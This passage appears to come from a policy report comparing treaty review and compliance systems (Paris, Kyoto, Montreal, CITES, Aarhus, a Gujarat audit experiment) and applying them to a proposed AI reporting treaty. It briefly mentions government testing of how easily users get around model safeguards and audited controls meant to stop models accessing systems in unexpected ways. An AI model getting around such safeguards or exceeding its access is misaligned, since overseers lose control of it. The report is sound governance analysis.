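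Reviewers can work from their own countries, meet in one place to review several parties, or visit the party. The rules require a visit, the most demanding form of review, for a party's first report and for at least two reports in ten years. However, the party has to consent, and developing countries with limited capacity may choose a review elsewhere. In May 2026, reviewers met in Kigali to examine a group of the least developed countries together for the first time, according to the UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026).

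Most of the work leads up to or follows a single "review week":

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Secretariat and party agree the date of the review week | At least 14 weeks before it |
| Secretariat appoints the team | At least 10 weeks before it |
| Team sends its first questions | At least 4 weeks before it |
| Party answers | Within 2 weeks of each request |
| Team gives the party its draft findings | By the end of the review week |
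| Team sends the party a draft report | Within 2 months of the review week |
| Party comments | Within 1 month |
| Team completes the report | Within 1 month of the comments |

If everyone uses the full time allowed, the report is finished about 32 weeks after the date is fixed. Developing countries that need longer can take three months to comment, which brings the total to about 41 weeks. The whole process should take no more than a year.

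The review team makes a "recommendation" if a party has broken a mandatory reporting rule, for example by leaving out its inventory tables, and an "encouragement" if it has fallen short of an optional one. The secretariat publishes the final report. A party can mark information as confidential if it explains why, and the reviewers must then keep it secret even after the review ends.

### What reviewers may not judge

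Reviewers must work in a "non-intrusive, non-punitive manner" that respects national sovereignty. They may not make political judgements or question a developing country's claim that it needs flexibility. They also may not say whether a party's target, domestic policies or financial support for other countries is adequate.

These limits affect even simple questions. Suppose a country promises to cut its emissions by 15% on its own, and by 30% if it receives enough foreign aid. Under guidance that the lead reviewers agreed in May 2026, the team should not assess whether the aid arrived, because the government decides that for itself. If the government replies that it received only part of the aid, the team doesn't assess progress towards the 30% target unless the government asks it to.

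A reviewer can point out that a country has left a gas out of its inventory, but not that its target is too weak. Without this limit, governments that chose their own targets would probably not have accepted compulsory review.

### Questions from other governments

The second stage is called "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". Three months before a session, the secretariat opens an online platform where any party can submit written questions. The party under review should answer at least a month before the session, although it may reply that a question is outside the scope of the review. It then gives a presentation and takes more questions in a meeting that anyone can watch online. If a party has still not filed a report a year after the deadline, the secretariat is expected to arrange a session for it anyway.

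In June 2026, a record 37 parties, including China, Japan, Germany and Brazil, presented their reports, according to UN Climate Change's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). They received 148 written questions from 25 parties, an average of four per presenting party. About half the questions concerned climate targets and policies for cutting emissions, and about a fifth concerned the laws and offices behind the reports.

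Only governments can ask questions, while campaigners, researchers and companies may observe. C2ES (2026) argues that these observers should be much more involved, and that governments should treat frank questions as a chance to discuss problems rather than as a confrontation. Diplomats have reason to be gentle, since a government that asks hard questions at one session may have to answer some at a later one.

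By 17 November 2026, expert teams had completed 112 reviews of the 140 first reports, and 80 parties had taken part in a questioning session, according to the UNFCCC. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* reports 50 reviews by the end of 2025, involving more than 300 experts. The pace has since quickened, with another 62 completed in less than eleven months of 2026. But the next reports are due on 31 December, before teams have finished reviewing the first ones.

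Expert review is short of both money and reviewers. The lead reviewers noted that the secretariat's plans for the rest of 2026 and for 2027 depended on extra funding. CoPACB (2019), a coalition that works on capacity building under the agreement, had already recommended recruiting more reviewers and supporting them financially.

### Stricter reviews under Kyoto

Reviewers had more power under the Kyoto Protocol, whose emission limits were binding. If part of a party's inventory was missing or badly estimated, and the party did not fix the problem when asked, the reviewers could replace the figure with a cautious estimate of their own. For example, if a party reported 2 million tonnes of landfill emissions but could not document the figure, and the reviewers thought the true amount lay between 1.9 and 2.7 million, they would choose a figure towards the top of that range. For the base year,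 against which the party's cuts were measured, they would choose a low figure.

This rule gave governments a reason to keep good records, because any doubt counted against them. Under the Paris Agreement, reviewers can recommend that a party improve its estimate, but the party's own figure remains in use.

Kyoto reviewers could also refer a possible breach to the protocol's compliance committee. van Deursen and Gupta (2024), in *Is Enhanced Transparency the “Backbone” of the Paris Agreement?*, trace how the reviews changed:

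| Rules | Review of developed countries | Review of developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Assessment against binding targets, with possible referral to the compliance committee | None |
| Cancun Agreements, 2010 | Examination of progress towards voluntary targets | A lighter analysis of reported actions, and an exchange of views |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Consideration of progress towards self-chosen targets | The same, with some flexibility |

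Review has become stricter for developing countries and somewhat weaker for rich ones. Far more countries are now under review, but this may have required giving reviewers fewer powers. The United States, for example, never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, so that treaty's stricter reviews did not apply to it.

### Does review change anything?

Officials and campaigners often call transparency the "backbone" of the Paris Agreement. They reason that countries choose their own targets and face weak enforcement, so the pressure to do more has to come from public reports and reviews.

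Van Deursen and Gupta studied accounts of 25 negotiating sessions between 2009 and 2015 and compared the reporting and review rules before and after the Paris Agreement. They found that transparency had served as a compromise between governments that wanted binding targets and governments that refused them. South Africa was among those that objected at the time, warning that "transparency is no substitute for legal force". The new reporting and review duties fell mostly on developing countries, even though rich countries' targets had become looser.

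Van Deursen and Gupta argue that more detailed reports will not make countries' efforts comparable while each country picks its own baseline year. Suppose two countries both promise to cut emissions by 30%, one from its 1990 level and the other from its 2005 level. If the second country's emissions grew by 20% between those years, its promise amounts to a cut of only 16% from its 1990 level. Reviewers can confirm both countries' figures without establishing which is doing more. Van Deursen and Gupta conclude that review is likely to achieve most when targets are specific and mandatory.

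However, they worked mainly from legal texts and negotiating records, and published before the first Paris reports were due. Talley and co-authors at the Center for Global Sustainability, writing in October 2026, were able to examine the first round and were more positive. They saw the number and range of countries that had reported as a sign that governments were taking the agreement seriously, and described the expert reviews as constructive. Their main criticism was that civil society and governments gave little attention to the questioning sessions.

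The two assessments are compatible. Talley and co-authors show that the process works, while van Deursen and Gupta ask whether it leads to larger emission cuts, which nobody has shown. The record of earlier climate reviews is discouraging even on reporting, since countries varied widely in how well they followed the mandatory reporting rules, with no clear general improvement after 2014.

Researchers can't easily tell from treaties whether review changes behaviour, because nearly every party goes through the same review and there is no similar unreviewed group to compare them with. The best evidence that outside checks can change behaviour comes from factories, and it also suggests that much depends on who pays the checker.

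### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The state's High Court had added safeguards that look strict on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work.

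Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all said the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

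The researchers and the state regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 factories to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
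| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, which implies a rate of about 6%. The readings they reported were also 50 to 70% higher.

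Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so better auditors can't explain the result. About six months after the last audits, average pollution from factories in the reformed group had also fallen by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between factories) relative to the others. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

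Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they could not say how much each one contributed. The experiment also covered factories in only one Indian state. Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, because two engineers with the same equipment should get about the same reading. The regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity, and truthful audits might have changed much less if nobody had been able to act on them.

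### Auditors in Kyoto's offset scheme

In the Kyoto Protocol's credit scheme for developing countries, companies paid private firms to audit their projects. The auditor had to approve each project and later confirm its emission cuts before the UN issued credits, so a strict auditor cost its client money.

DW's *The carbon trade* reports both sides of the argument over this arrangement. A trade association whose members included auditors insisted the auditors would not falsify their work. The carbon-market researcher Schneider said auditors sometimes behaved like "a facilitator or mediator", and those who displeased developers risked losing future contracts. One developer sued an auditor in China for not recommending its project under another scheme.

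The UN board in charge supervised the auditors. After a spot check, it suspended the Norwegian firm DNV, one of the largest auditors, for five breaches of procedure, according to Reuters' *UN Suspends Clean Energy Project Auditor*. Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors* later reported that the board had suspended three firms in 15 months and partially suspended a fourth.

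The board was evidently willing to suspend auditors, but doing so could harm developers who had done nothing wrong. DNV's clients, for example, could not register projects or claim credits through the firm during its suspension. Suspending an auditor becomes harder as a few firms hold more of the market. The suspensions also did not fix the original problem, because developers still chose and paid the auditors who returned to work.

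### Who checks AI reports now

OECD staff check only whether companies' reports under the Hiroshima framework are complete, and nobody routinely checks whether they are true. Two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test the models themselves. They assess whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons, and how easily users can get around the models' safeguards.

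AI safety institutes have depended largely on agreements with companies for access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The EU has a stronger legal position because the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

The US government expanded voluntary testing in 2026. An executive order of 2 June provided for a review period before release, according to a summary by the consultancy EY, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes the framework that followed in August, which lets companies submit advanced models for confidential government testing up to 30 days before public release. The threshold for which models qualify is classified. Other governments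 therefore can't tell which models should have been tested or what the tests found.

Nine countries and the EU launched a network of their AI safety institutes in November 2024. China did not join the network, which was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Members have tested the same models together and compared methods, which is closer to the work of Europe's air monitoring stations than to expert review. The network does not examine reports from companies or its own members.

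Outside auditors are about to enter the picture. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In early December they agreed dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

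- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditing this is sensible, but the auditors may start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and Stan points out that they have no deadline for finishing.

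Each company will also hire its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. This may matter even more for AI, because an evaluator who offends a developer could lose access to its models as well as the fee. Nearly a third of the Gujarat audits were false even though auditors faced penalties for false reports, so concern for their reputations and scrutiny from the whole industry may not be enough to keep AI auditors honest. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, changing who chooses and pays the auditors would probably improve the system more than giving them more to check.

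### A review procedure for AI

An international body could review what governments submit on the reporting form outlined earlier by combining the Paris roster with the payment rules from Gujarat. Governments and AI institutes would nominate reviewers, and the body's staff would assign them. No reviewer would examine their own country, or a company where they had recently worked or whose shares they held. A government could reject named reviewers, as states can with nuclear inspectors, but only a few, so that it couldn't in effect choose its own team.

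A central fund would pay reviewers a fee high enough to cover the work properly. Large developers could contribute in proportion to their training compute, provided that no company could withhold money from a particular reviewer. Finding qualified reviewers would be harder than raising the money, because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. But far fewer countries would need a full review than under the Paris Agreement. If five countries had frontier developers and each review took eight people, forty reviewers could cover them all.

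Reviewers would need different access for different entries in a report. For chips and training runs, they could mostly work from purchase records and the registers of chip use. For unreleased models, they would need to visit the company, read the test results and speak to the staff who ran the tests. A second institute, chosen at random, could then repeat a fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. Both sets of tests would have to use the same settings and number of attempts, or a difference in method could be mistaken for false reporting.

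The Paris timetable would be far too slow, since governments would file the main AI figures every three months. A faster version could finish within ten weeks:

| Weeks after filing | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Staff look for gaps, compare the figures with trade data and assign a team |
| 2 | The team sends written questions |
| 4 | The government and its developers answer |
| 5 | The team visits companies and data centres |
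| 7 | The team sends the government a draft report |
| 9 | The government comments |
| 10 | The body publishes the public version |

Most of the time saved would come from keeping trained reviewers with security clearance on standby, which avoids spending weeks assembling a team. Countries would have two weeks to answer questions, which is no shorter than under the Paris rules. A full review once a year would be enough for most countries with frontier developers. In other quarters, reviewers would do only the first week's check unless they found something odd. Countries that reported only zeros could share a group review like the one in Kigali.

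Ten weeks is still too long to wait when deciding whether to release a model. Institutes would have to test models before release under separate arrangements, and the review team would check afterwards whether the government had reported the results accurately.

Confidentiality would require more layers of protection than the Paris rules provide. Reviewers could be limited to viewing model details and test methods on company premises, without taking copies. Their report could have a restricted and a public version, like the form itself. For every entry, including confidential ones, the public version should show whether reviewers confirmed it, could not confirm it or did not examine it, so that outsiders know how far to trust figures they cannot see.

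The Kyoto rule on cautious estimates would fit AI well. If a government could not explain 6 million chip-hours, as in the earlier example, reviewers could list the largest training run those hours allowed as possibly undeclared until the government produced better records. This would give the government a reason to find those records.

The Paris Agreement's ban on reviewers judging adequacy would suit AI less well. Reviewers could leave it to governments to decide whether a country is developing AI too quickly. But if they could not say that a company's tests were too weak to support its claims, they might confirm that a test had taken place but be unable to say it was worthless. Some governments will resist giving reviewers this power. A narrow version, limited to judging whether the evidence supports the report's claims, is worth insisting on even if the reporting form has to be shorter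 in exchange.

After a government publishes its report, other governments could submit written questions for two weeks, and the reporting government could answer within another two. Twice a year, the governments could meet in public to discuss the answers. Independent researchers, AI institutes and campaign groups should be able to submit questions too. They can ask questions that diplomats would rather avoid, because they don't have to worry about their own country's review.

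## What follows a missing report or a breach: help, pressure and sanctions

When reviewers find that a report is missing or that a country has exceeded a limit, governments have to decide what to do about it. Parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed a compliance procedure for this in 1992. It begins with a letter from the secretariat and can end in a ban on trade, a step the parties first took in November 2025.

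### The ozone procedure, step by step

1. Query: secretariat staff compare a party's figures with its limits and write to the party if something looks wrong. The party has three months to explain or correct the figures.
2. Committee: if the query doesn't settle the matter, staff refer it to the implementation committee, whose ten member governments serve two-year terms. The committee can invite the party to explain itself in person.
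3. Plan of action: a party that really has exceeded a limit proposes yearly targets for getting back under it, along with the laws or import quotas it will use.
4. Decision: the meeting of the parties declares the breach, accepts or rejects the plan, and chooses from a list of measures. Item A is assistance, item B is a caution, and item C is the suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty.

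Many cases end at the first step. In October 2025 the secretariat had 16 parties on its list of possible breaches, according to UNEP. By July 2026, several countries had cleared themselves by correcting their data or revising their baselines.

A government can also report its own breach, as Israel did in September 2025. Israel used 4.33 weighted tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, against a limit of 1.60, because a wartime emergency order lifted import limits for defence and medical uses. The order expired in October 2025, and consumption for that year was 0.47 tonnes. When Israel's representative appeared before the committee in July 2026, the members from Lebanon and Saudi Arabia did not take part in the discussion.

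The committee can object when a plan is too slow. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines used 45,975 tonnes of CO2 equivalent of HFCs in 2024, 82% above its limit. It blamed rebuilding after a volcanic eruption and a growing tourist industry, and proposed to return to compliance in 2034. Several members thought this far too long, and the parties asked for a new plan, which moved the date up to 2027. The country met its limit in 2025 by restricting imports, but repair shops then ran short of refrigerant, so the government raised the quota again for 2026.

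Parties often offer help and issue a warning in the same decision. In November 2025 they declared Saint Vincent, Mali, Tajikistan and Zambia in breach of their HFC limits. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025), countries that worked towards their limits or supplied the missing information would keep their good standing and aid. Where appropriate, the decisions also warned them that stronger measures could follow. So a country has good reason to answer the secretariat's letters even when the answer is embarrassing.

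### The Multilateral Fund

The aid comes from the Multilateral Fund, which the parties set up in 1990. Richer countries pay into it, and developing countries draw on it for the extra costs of complying with the treaty. For example, if a factory would normally spend $900,000 to replace an old production line, but a line that avoids HFCs costs $1.4 million, the fund would consider paying the $500,000 difference. It also helps pay for national ozone offices.

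A committee of 14 governments, half from each group, approves the projects. At its meeting in mid-2026, it approved more than $111 million in projects. By October 2026, the fund had approved first-stage plans for cutting HFCs in 91 countries, at a total cost of $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). That is an average of about $1.9 million per country.

This money makes reporting worthwhile for a small ministry. It pays the staff who collect the figures, and the figures help determine how much the country can ask for. An official who neglects the annual form puts future projects at risk, and possibly the office too. Few other environmental treaties give civil servants such a direct reason to file on time.

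The fund's next budget is much smaller than developing countries wanted:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agreed for 2024–2026, the largest budget so far | $965 million |
| Experts' estimate of needs for 2027–2029 | $1.230–1.692 billion |
| Agreed for 2027–2029 | $695 million |
| of which new contributions | $360 million |
| of which unspent money carried over | $335 million |

allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) gives the estimate, and an account by the Ozone Secretariat describes the November agreement. The parties agreed on a sum between 41% and 57% of what their own experts had recommended. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought the sum too low.

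Donors also had reason to question the funding estimates. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Australia, New Zealand and the United States complained that earlier estimates had been too high and had left a large unspent balance. The experts had calculated cuts from each country's baseline, while Canada, the EU, Japan and the United States wanted them to use actual consumption. Botswana's baseline, for example, is more than double what it used in the baseline years, so donors could pay for reductions from a level the country never reached. But money can also go unspent because a small office is slow to prepare projects, and cutting the budget won't speed up that work.

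### North Korea

North Korea exceeded its limits on HCFCs in 2019. In October 2020 it sent the committee a plan to return to compliance by 2023, and said carrying it out would depend on technical and financial help from the fund. The country kept to the plan in 2020 and 2022 but not in the other years. The figures below, from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*, are in tonnes weighted by ozone-depleting potential.

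| Year | Production | Production limit | Consumption | Consumption limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.81 | 24.80 | 58.03 | 58.00 |
| 2023 | 24.77 | 0 | 57.76 | 33.20 |
| 2024 | 21.61 | 17.9 | 51.43 | 50.7 |

The 2021 excess was tiny, but the committee treats even a marginal excess as a breach. In March 2024 two North Korean representatives told the secretariat that it was a calculation error. A short letter requesting a correction might have closed that part of the case, but the government never sent one. The 2023 breach was much more serious, since production should have stopped altogether and consumption was 74% over the limit. (The limits for 2024 are higher because they are the protocol's general limits, not targets from the plan.)

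The committee asked for an explanation or a new plan in five recommendations, and the parties issued three cautions. A North Korean representative attended the committee's meeting in July 2025 and said his country had partly banned imports but had received no technology or money. He did not supply the explanation or the plan. In November 2025 the parties suspended all HCFC trade with North Korea until its data show that it has returned to compliance or the parties decide otherwise.

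North Korea replied in December that the suspension was "wholly unacceptable". It said its plan had always depended on assistance resuming, which had never happened. It added that it expected no cooperation but would go on meeting its international obligations.

The complaint about aid is largely true. According to UNEP, UN Security Council sanctions had stopped all earlier work on North Korea's ozone office and HCFC phase-out. When secretariat staff met a North Korean diplomat in Bangkok in July 2026, he said his country could not return to compliance while the sanctions remained. The staff answered that lifting them was outside their mandate. However, the sanctions did not prevent the government from answering letters, and UNEP could have offered information and advice without breaking them, but North Korea never asked for any.

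It is also unclear what the suspension can achieve. No party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021, so the only reported trade left to stop was some small purchases from it. But the country's own figures for 2024, with consumption of 51.43 weighted tonnes and production of 21.61, imply net imports of about 30 weighted tonnes. If that was all HCFC-22, the most widely used of these chemicals, it comes to roughly 540 tonnes of gas. Either somebody was shipping HCFCs to North Korea without reporting it, or the figures are wrong. Governments would have to find any unreported shipments before a trade ban could affect them.

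The committee's latest steps are modest. In July 2026 it urged North Korea to set up a reliable communication channel and gave it 60 days to reply, after which the secretariat could seek help from a third party. It also asked for a summary of how the Security Council sanctions would affect a new plan, and a study of whether an online workshop was feasible. By then North Korea had not reported its 2025 data.

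### The empty committee seats

At the meeting where they suspended North Korea's trade, the parties could not agree on who should sit on the committee. By custom, regional groups nominate members by consensus. The Eastern European group failed to agree, and Czechia nominated itself for the remaining seat. Many governments supported it. Others objected that a country could not nominate itself, and accused Czechia of trying to exclude five Central Asian states from the group.

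Five of the ten seats stayed empty until July 2026, when the parties approved the members by acclamation at an extraordinary meeting. Azerbaijan, not Czechia, attended the committee's meeting that month as a member. The secretariat could have convened the five remaining members in an emergency, but the dispute made the committee meet later than usual. Governments were still arguing about the regional group in November.

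A similar dispute could paralyse an AI treaty much faster, because governments would have more at stake in who judges them. To avoid this, the treaty could let existing members serve until they are replaced and require a vote on any seat still disputed after a month.

### Wildlife, climate and public access

Other treaties give their committees very different powers:

| Treaty | Who can start a case | Strongest measure |
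|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | The secretariat, another party or the party itself | Suspension of treaty rights, including trade |
| CITES | Mainly the secretariat | A recommendation that all parties stop trading listed species with the country |
| Paris Agreement | The committee itself, or the party | A finding of fact or a recommended plan |
| Aarhus Convention | The secretariat, parties and members of the public | Suspension of treaty rights |

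CITES has used trade measures far more often than the ozone treaty has. Its standing committee, a group of governments that acts between full meetings, can recommend suspending wildlife trade with a country that has no adequate wildlife law, exports too much of a species, or fails to send annual reports for three years without good reason. In recent years about 30 countries at a time have been under some suspension, though many suspensions cover only a few species.

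A threat to stop all of a country's trade in listed species can work quickly. Thailand faced a ban in 1991, passed a new wildlife law and had the ban lifted the following year. In March 2023, parties were told to stop commercial trade in all listed species with Mexico because it had not controlled fishing that threatened the vaquita, a very rare porpoise. The trade at risk included crocodile skins and other valuable exports unrelated to the vaquita, and the suspension ended within weeks, after the government produced a better plan. But Guinea came under a general ban in 2013 over false export permits, and the ban was still in place ten years later. A suspension does little when the exporters it hurts have no influence over the officials who issue the permits.

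The Paris committee has no such powers. Its twelve members must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". They open a case automatically if a party has not submitted a climate target or a required report. They can then talk to the government, help it approach sources of finance, recommend a plan or publish a finding that the document is missing. They cannot open a case because a target is weak or a country has missed it.

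The committee has many possible cases. New climate targets were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September, according to Finke. By 18 November 2026 the number had risen to 167, according to the UNFCCC. Most governments therefore submitted a target without any penalty, some of them more than a year late. Peer pressure and upcoming annual conferences are more likely explanations than the committee, which few people outside the negotiations have heard of.

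The Aarhus committee is the most open. Its nine members serve as individuals, and any person or organisation can send it a complaint. It rejects anonymous complaints but can keep a complainant's identity confidential. Since 2004 the public has sent in more than 200 cases, while governments have raised only a handful. This supports Raustiala's doubts about relying on states to accuse one another. In one of the public cases, the committee found the EU in breach for making it too hard for campaigners to challenge its decisions, and the EU changed the law in 2021.

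In 2021 the Aarhus parties also suspended the rights of a member, Belarus, which had closed down an environmental group that had used the convention. The complaint system had exposed the abuse, but neither the committee nor the parties could reopen the group. Belarus left the convention the following year, and its citizens lost the right to complain under it.

### Can't comply or won't comply?

Two groups of scholars have drawn opposite lessons from cases like these. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states usually intend to keep their treaties. When states fail, it is usually because the rule is ambiguous, the government lacks the staff or money to carry it out, or change takes time. Because sanctions are costly to impose, rarely used and often seen as illegitimate, the Chayeses recommended managing the problem with clearer rules, reporting, discussion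 and aid.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high and enforcement rare, but thought this was mostly because treaties required so little. They measured a treaty's "depth" by how much it changes what states would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating while others obey, and the larger the punishment has to be. If a government would gain $10 million by cheating and has an even chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make cheating unprofitable on average.

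The ozone cases give the Chayeses a good deal of support. Many apparent breaches were arithmetic errors, and Mali had no working licensing system in the years that set its baseline. But funding is not always enough. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2025) found that 14 of 122 countries consumed more HFCs than their baselines, and eight of the 14 already had plans approved by the fund. Some of those plans may have been too new to have any effect, so the figure is a reason for caution but does not refute the Chayeses' view.

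Israel's breach fits neither theory well. The government knew the rule and had the means to obey it, but it put military and medical needs first. It also reported the breach openly and returned to compliance when the emergency ended. No plausible fine would have changed its wartime decision.

North Korea is a poor test of either approach because the parties had very little to offer or withhold. Security Council sanctions ruled out most aid, and there was hardly any recorded trade to suspend. The Chayeses could still point out that aid never came, and Downs and his co-authors could answer that five years of patient requests achieved nothing.

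The secret production of CFC-11 in China is better evidence for enforcement. The fund had already paid to close the country's CFC factories, but some manufacturers broke the law anyway because CFC-11 was cheap. The enforcement that helped stop them came from the Chinese government, which could close factories, rather than from the treaty's committee.

Almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, but Downs and his co-authors would expect this because so many baselines were generous. Harder tests will come in 2029, when most developing countries must cut 10% from their baselines, and in the 2030s, when the cuts become much deeper.

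The cases suggest that help works well for shallow duties, such as filing a report, but that deep duties also need a penalty large enough to matter to the country. An AI treaty that only required reports would impose mostly shallow duties. A cap on training compute would be a deep duty, because a government that secretly ignored it could gain a large military or commercial lead.

### What would attract states without frontier developers

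Most governments would have little to report about AI, so funding their reporting would not cost much. A grant of $400,000 a year would cover a small national AI office in many developing countries. Grants to 120 countries would total $48 million a year, about a fifth of the ozone fund's annual budget from 2027.

An office alone is not much of an attraction, however. Ozone aid helps a country to do something it wanted to do anyway, namely keep buildings cool and food cold. The equivalent for AI would be help in using the technology safely:

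- early warning of software weaknesses that new models can exploit, with engineers to help repair hospitals, banks and power grids
- tests of widely used models in local languages, which developers often neglect
- computing time for universities and public services
- training for regulators, including placements in the AI institutes of other countries

Early warning is probably the most valuable item, because countries without a frontier developer have no other way to get it. It would also give them a reason to stay in the treaty after the first grants run out.

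The fund's experience suggests that donors should base budgets on what countries actually spend, so that unspent money doesn't become an argument for cutting the total. It also suggests that a plan that depends on aid should specify what happens if the aid doesn't arrive. North Korea and the other parties never settled that question, and each side could later blame the other. An AI treaty could automatically postpone a deadline if promised help is late, but not the duty to report.

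### Chips, cloud services and markets

Governments could use trade measures against a serious breach of an AI treaty too. They have three main options:

| Measure | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop selling AI chips to the country | Slow, because installed chips work for years | Does little to a country that makes its own |
| Stop renting it computing power through cloud services | Days | Providers may not know who the real user is, and ordinary businesses suffer |
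| Close markets to its AI products | Weeks or months | Weak against developers with a large home market |

Chips look most like HCFCs, since governments would be withholding what makes the breach possible. The supply of chips is also concentrated in a few countries, so a ban would be easier to organise than one on a refrigerant made in dozens of factories. But a ban works only against a country that still has access to lose. The United States already restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, so there is less left to withhold. Promising to relax those controls in return for verified reports might be more effective than threatening to tighten them.

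The United States would be still harder to penalise. Its companies design the leading chips, so other countries could not easily cut off its supply. Those companies rely on factories in Taiwan and on Dutch chipmaking machines, but the Taiwanese and Dutch governments depend on American protection and would be very unlikely to withhold either. Closing markets to American developers is more realistic. They earn a great deal abroad, and the EU, Japan and India together could make a refusal to report expensive. Doing so would also deprive those countries' own firms of the best models, so they could keep up the threat only for a serious breach.

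A much smaller penalty is available for a missing report. The ozone parties suspended trade only in the chemicals that North Korea had failed to control, and left its other rights intact. Similarly, a government that did not file its AI report could lose access to the restricted versions of other governments' reports. This would not burden the other governments or require customs officers. But losing access would remove the reassurance that makes the treaty useful, so the suspension should end on the day the report arrives.

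An AI treaty would need a much tighter timetable than the ozone treaty. More than five years passed between North Korea's first breach and the suspension, which is longer than several generations of AI models last. The secretariat of an AI treaty could publish a late party's name the day after the deadline and give parties two weeks, not three months, to answer a query. The committee could meet online within another month. It could decide on assistance and cautions itself and leave only suspensions to the full meeting of the parties.

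### Who could complain

An AI treaty that relied on governments to accuse one another would probably produce few complaints. States have brought only a few of the Aarhus cases, and a government that complained about a rival's laboratories might have to reveal how its spies had learned of them. Complaints from others would therefore matter more.

Company staff have the best information. The Aarhus rule on identity would suit them, because a committee that knows who is complaining can judge whether that person had access to the facts. It can still withhold the name from the government and the employer. The Aarhus parties have also created a special rapporteur who can act quickly when someone suffers for using the convention. An AI treaty would need a similar post from the start, able to contact the government within days.

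Outside researchers could base complaints on public evidence. They might show that a released model was far above the capability band its government had reported, or that a data centre visible in satellite images was missing from the chip count. Other experts could check these complaints without exposing anyone. Competitors would be tempted to file complaints too, and the committee should accept theirs on the same terms, provided they declare their interest.

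The Aarhus committee has received more than 200 complaints in over two decades, or about ten a year, which a small body can manage. An AI committee would surely receive more. To handle them, it could reject complaints that named no specific duty or offered no evidence. It would need several full-time lawyers and engineers, and it would need to publish its reasons for each rejection so that staff could see it was not quietly dropping awkward complaints.

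### Leaving the treaty

A state that dislikes a ruling can leave. Canada gave notice of withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin. Under the protocol's rules, it would have had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. Japan left the whaling convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Like Belarus, both found leaving easier than complying, which limits how severe a treaty's penalties can usefully be.

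The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. On 7 January 2026, President Trump also ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Leaving the convention takes a year from formal notice, so the United States could not cease to be a party before January 2027. The panel is not a treaty, so a government can simply stop taking part. Even before the 2026 withdrawals, the United States missed the April 2025 deadline for its greenhouse gas inventory, and the public got the document only because a campaign group requested it under freedom of information law.

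American officials have behaved quite differently in the ozone treaty. In 2026 the United States sat on the committee that runs the Multilateral Fund and bargained hard over the new budget, probably partly because American companies sell the replacement chemicals. Another reason is that parties restrict trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a state that left would lose customers and suppliers. North Korea could not escape its suspension by leaving either, because outsiders face much the same restrictions.

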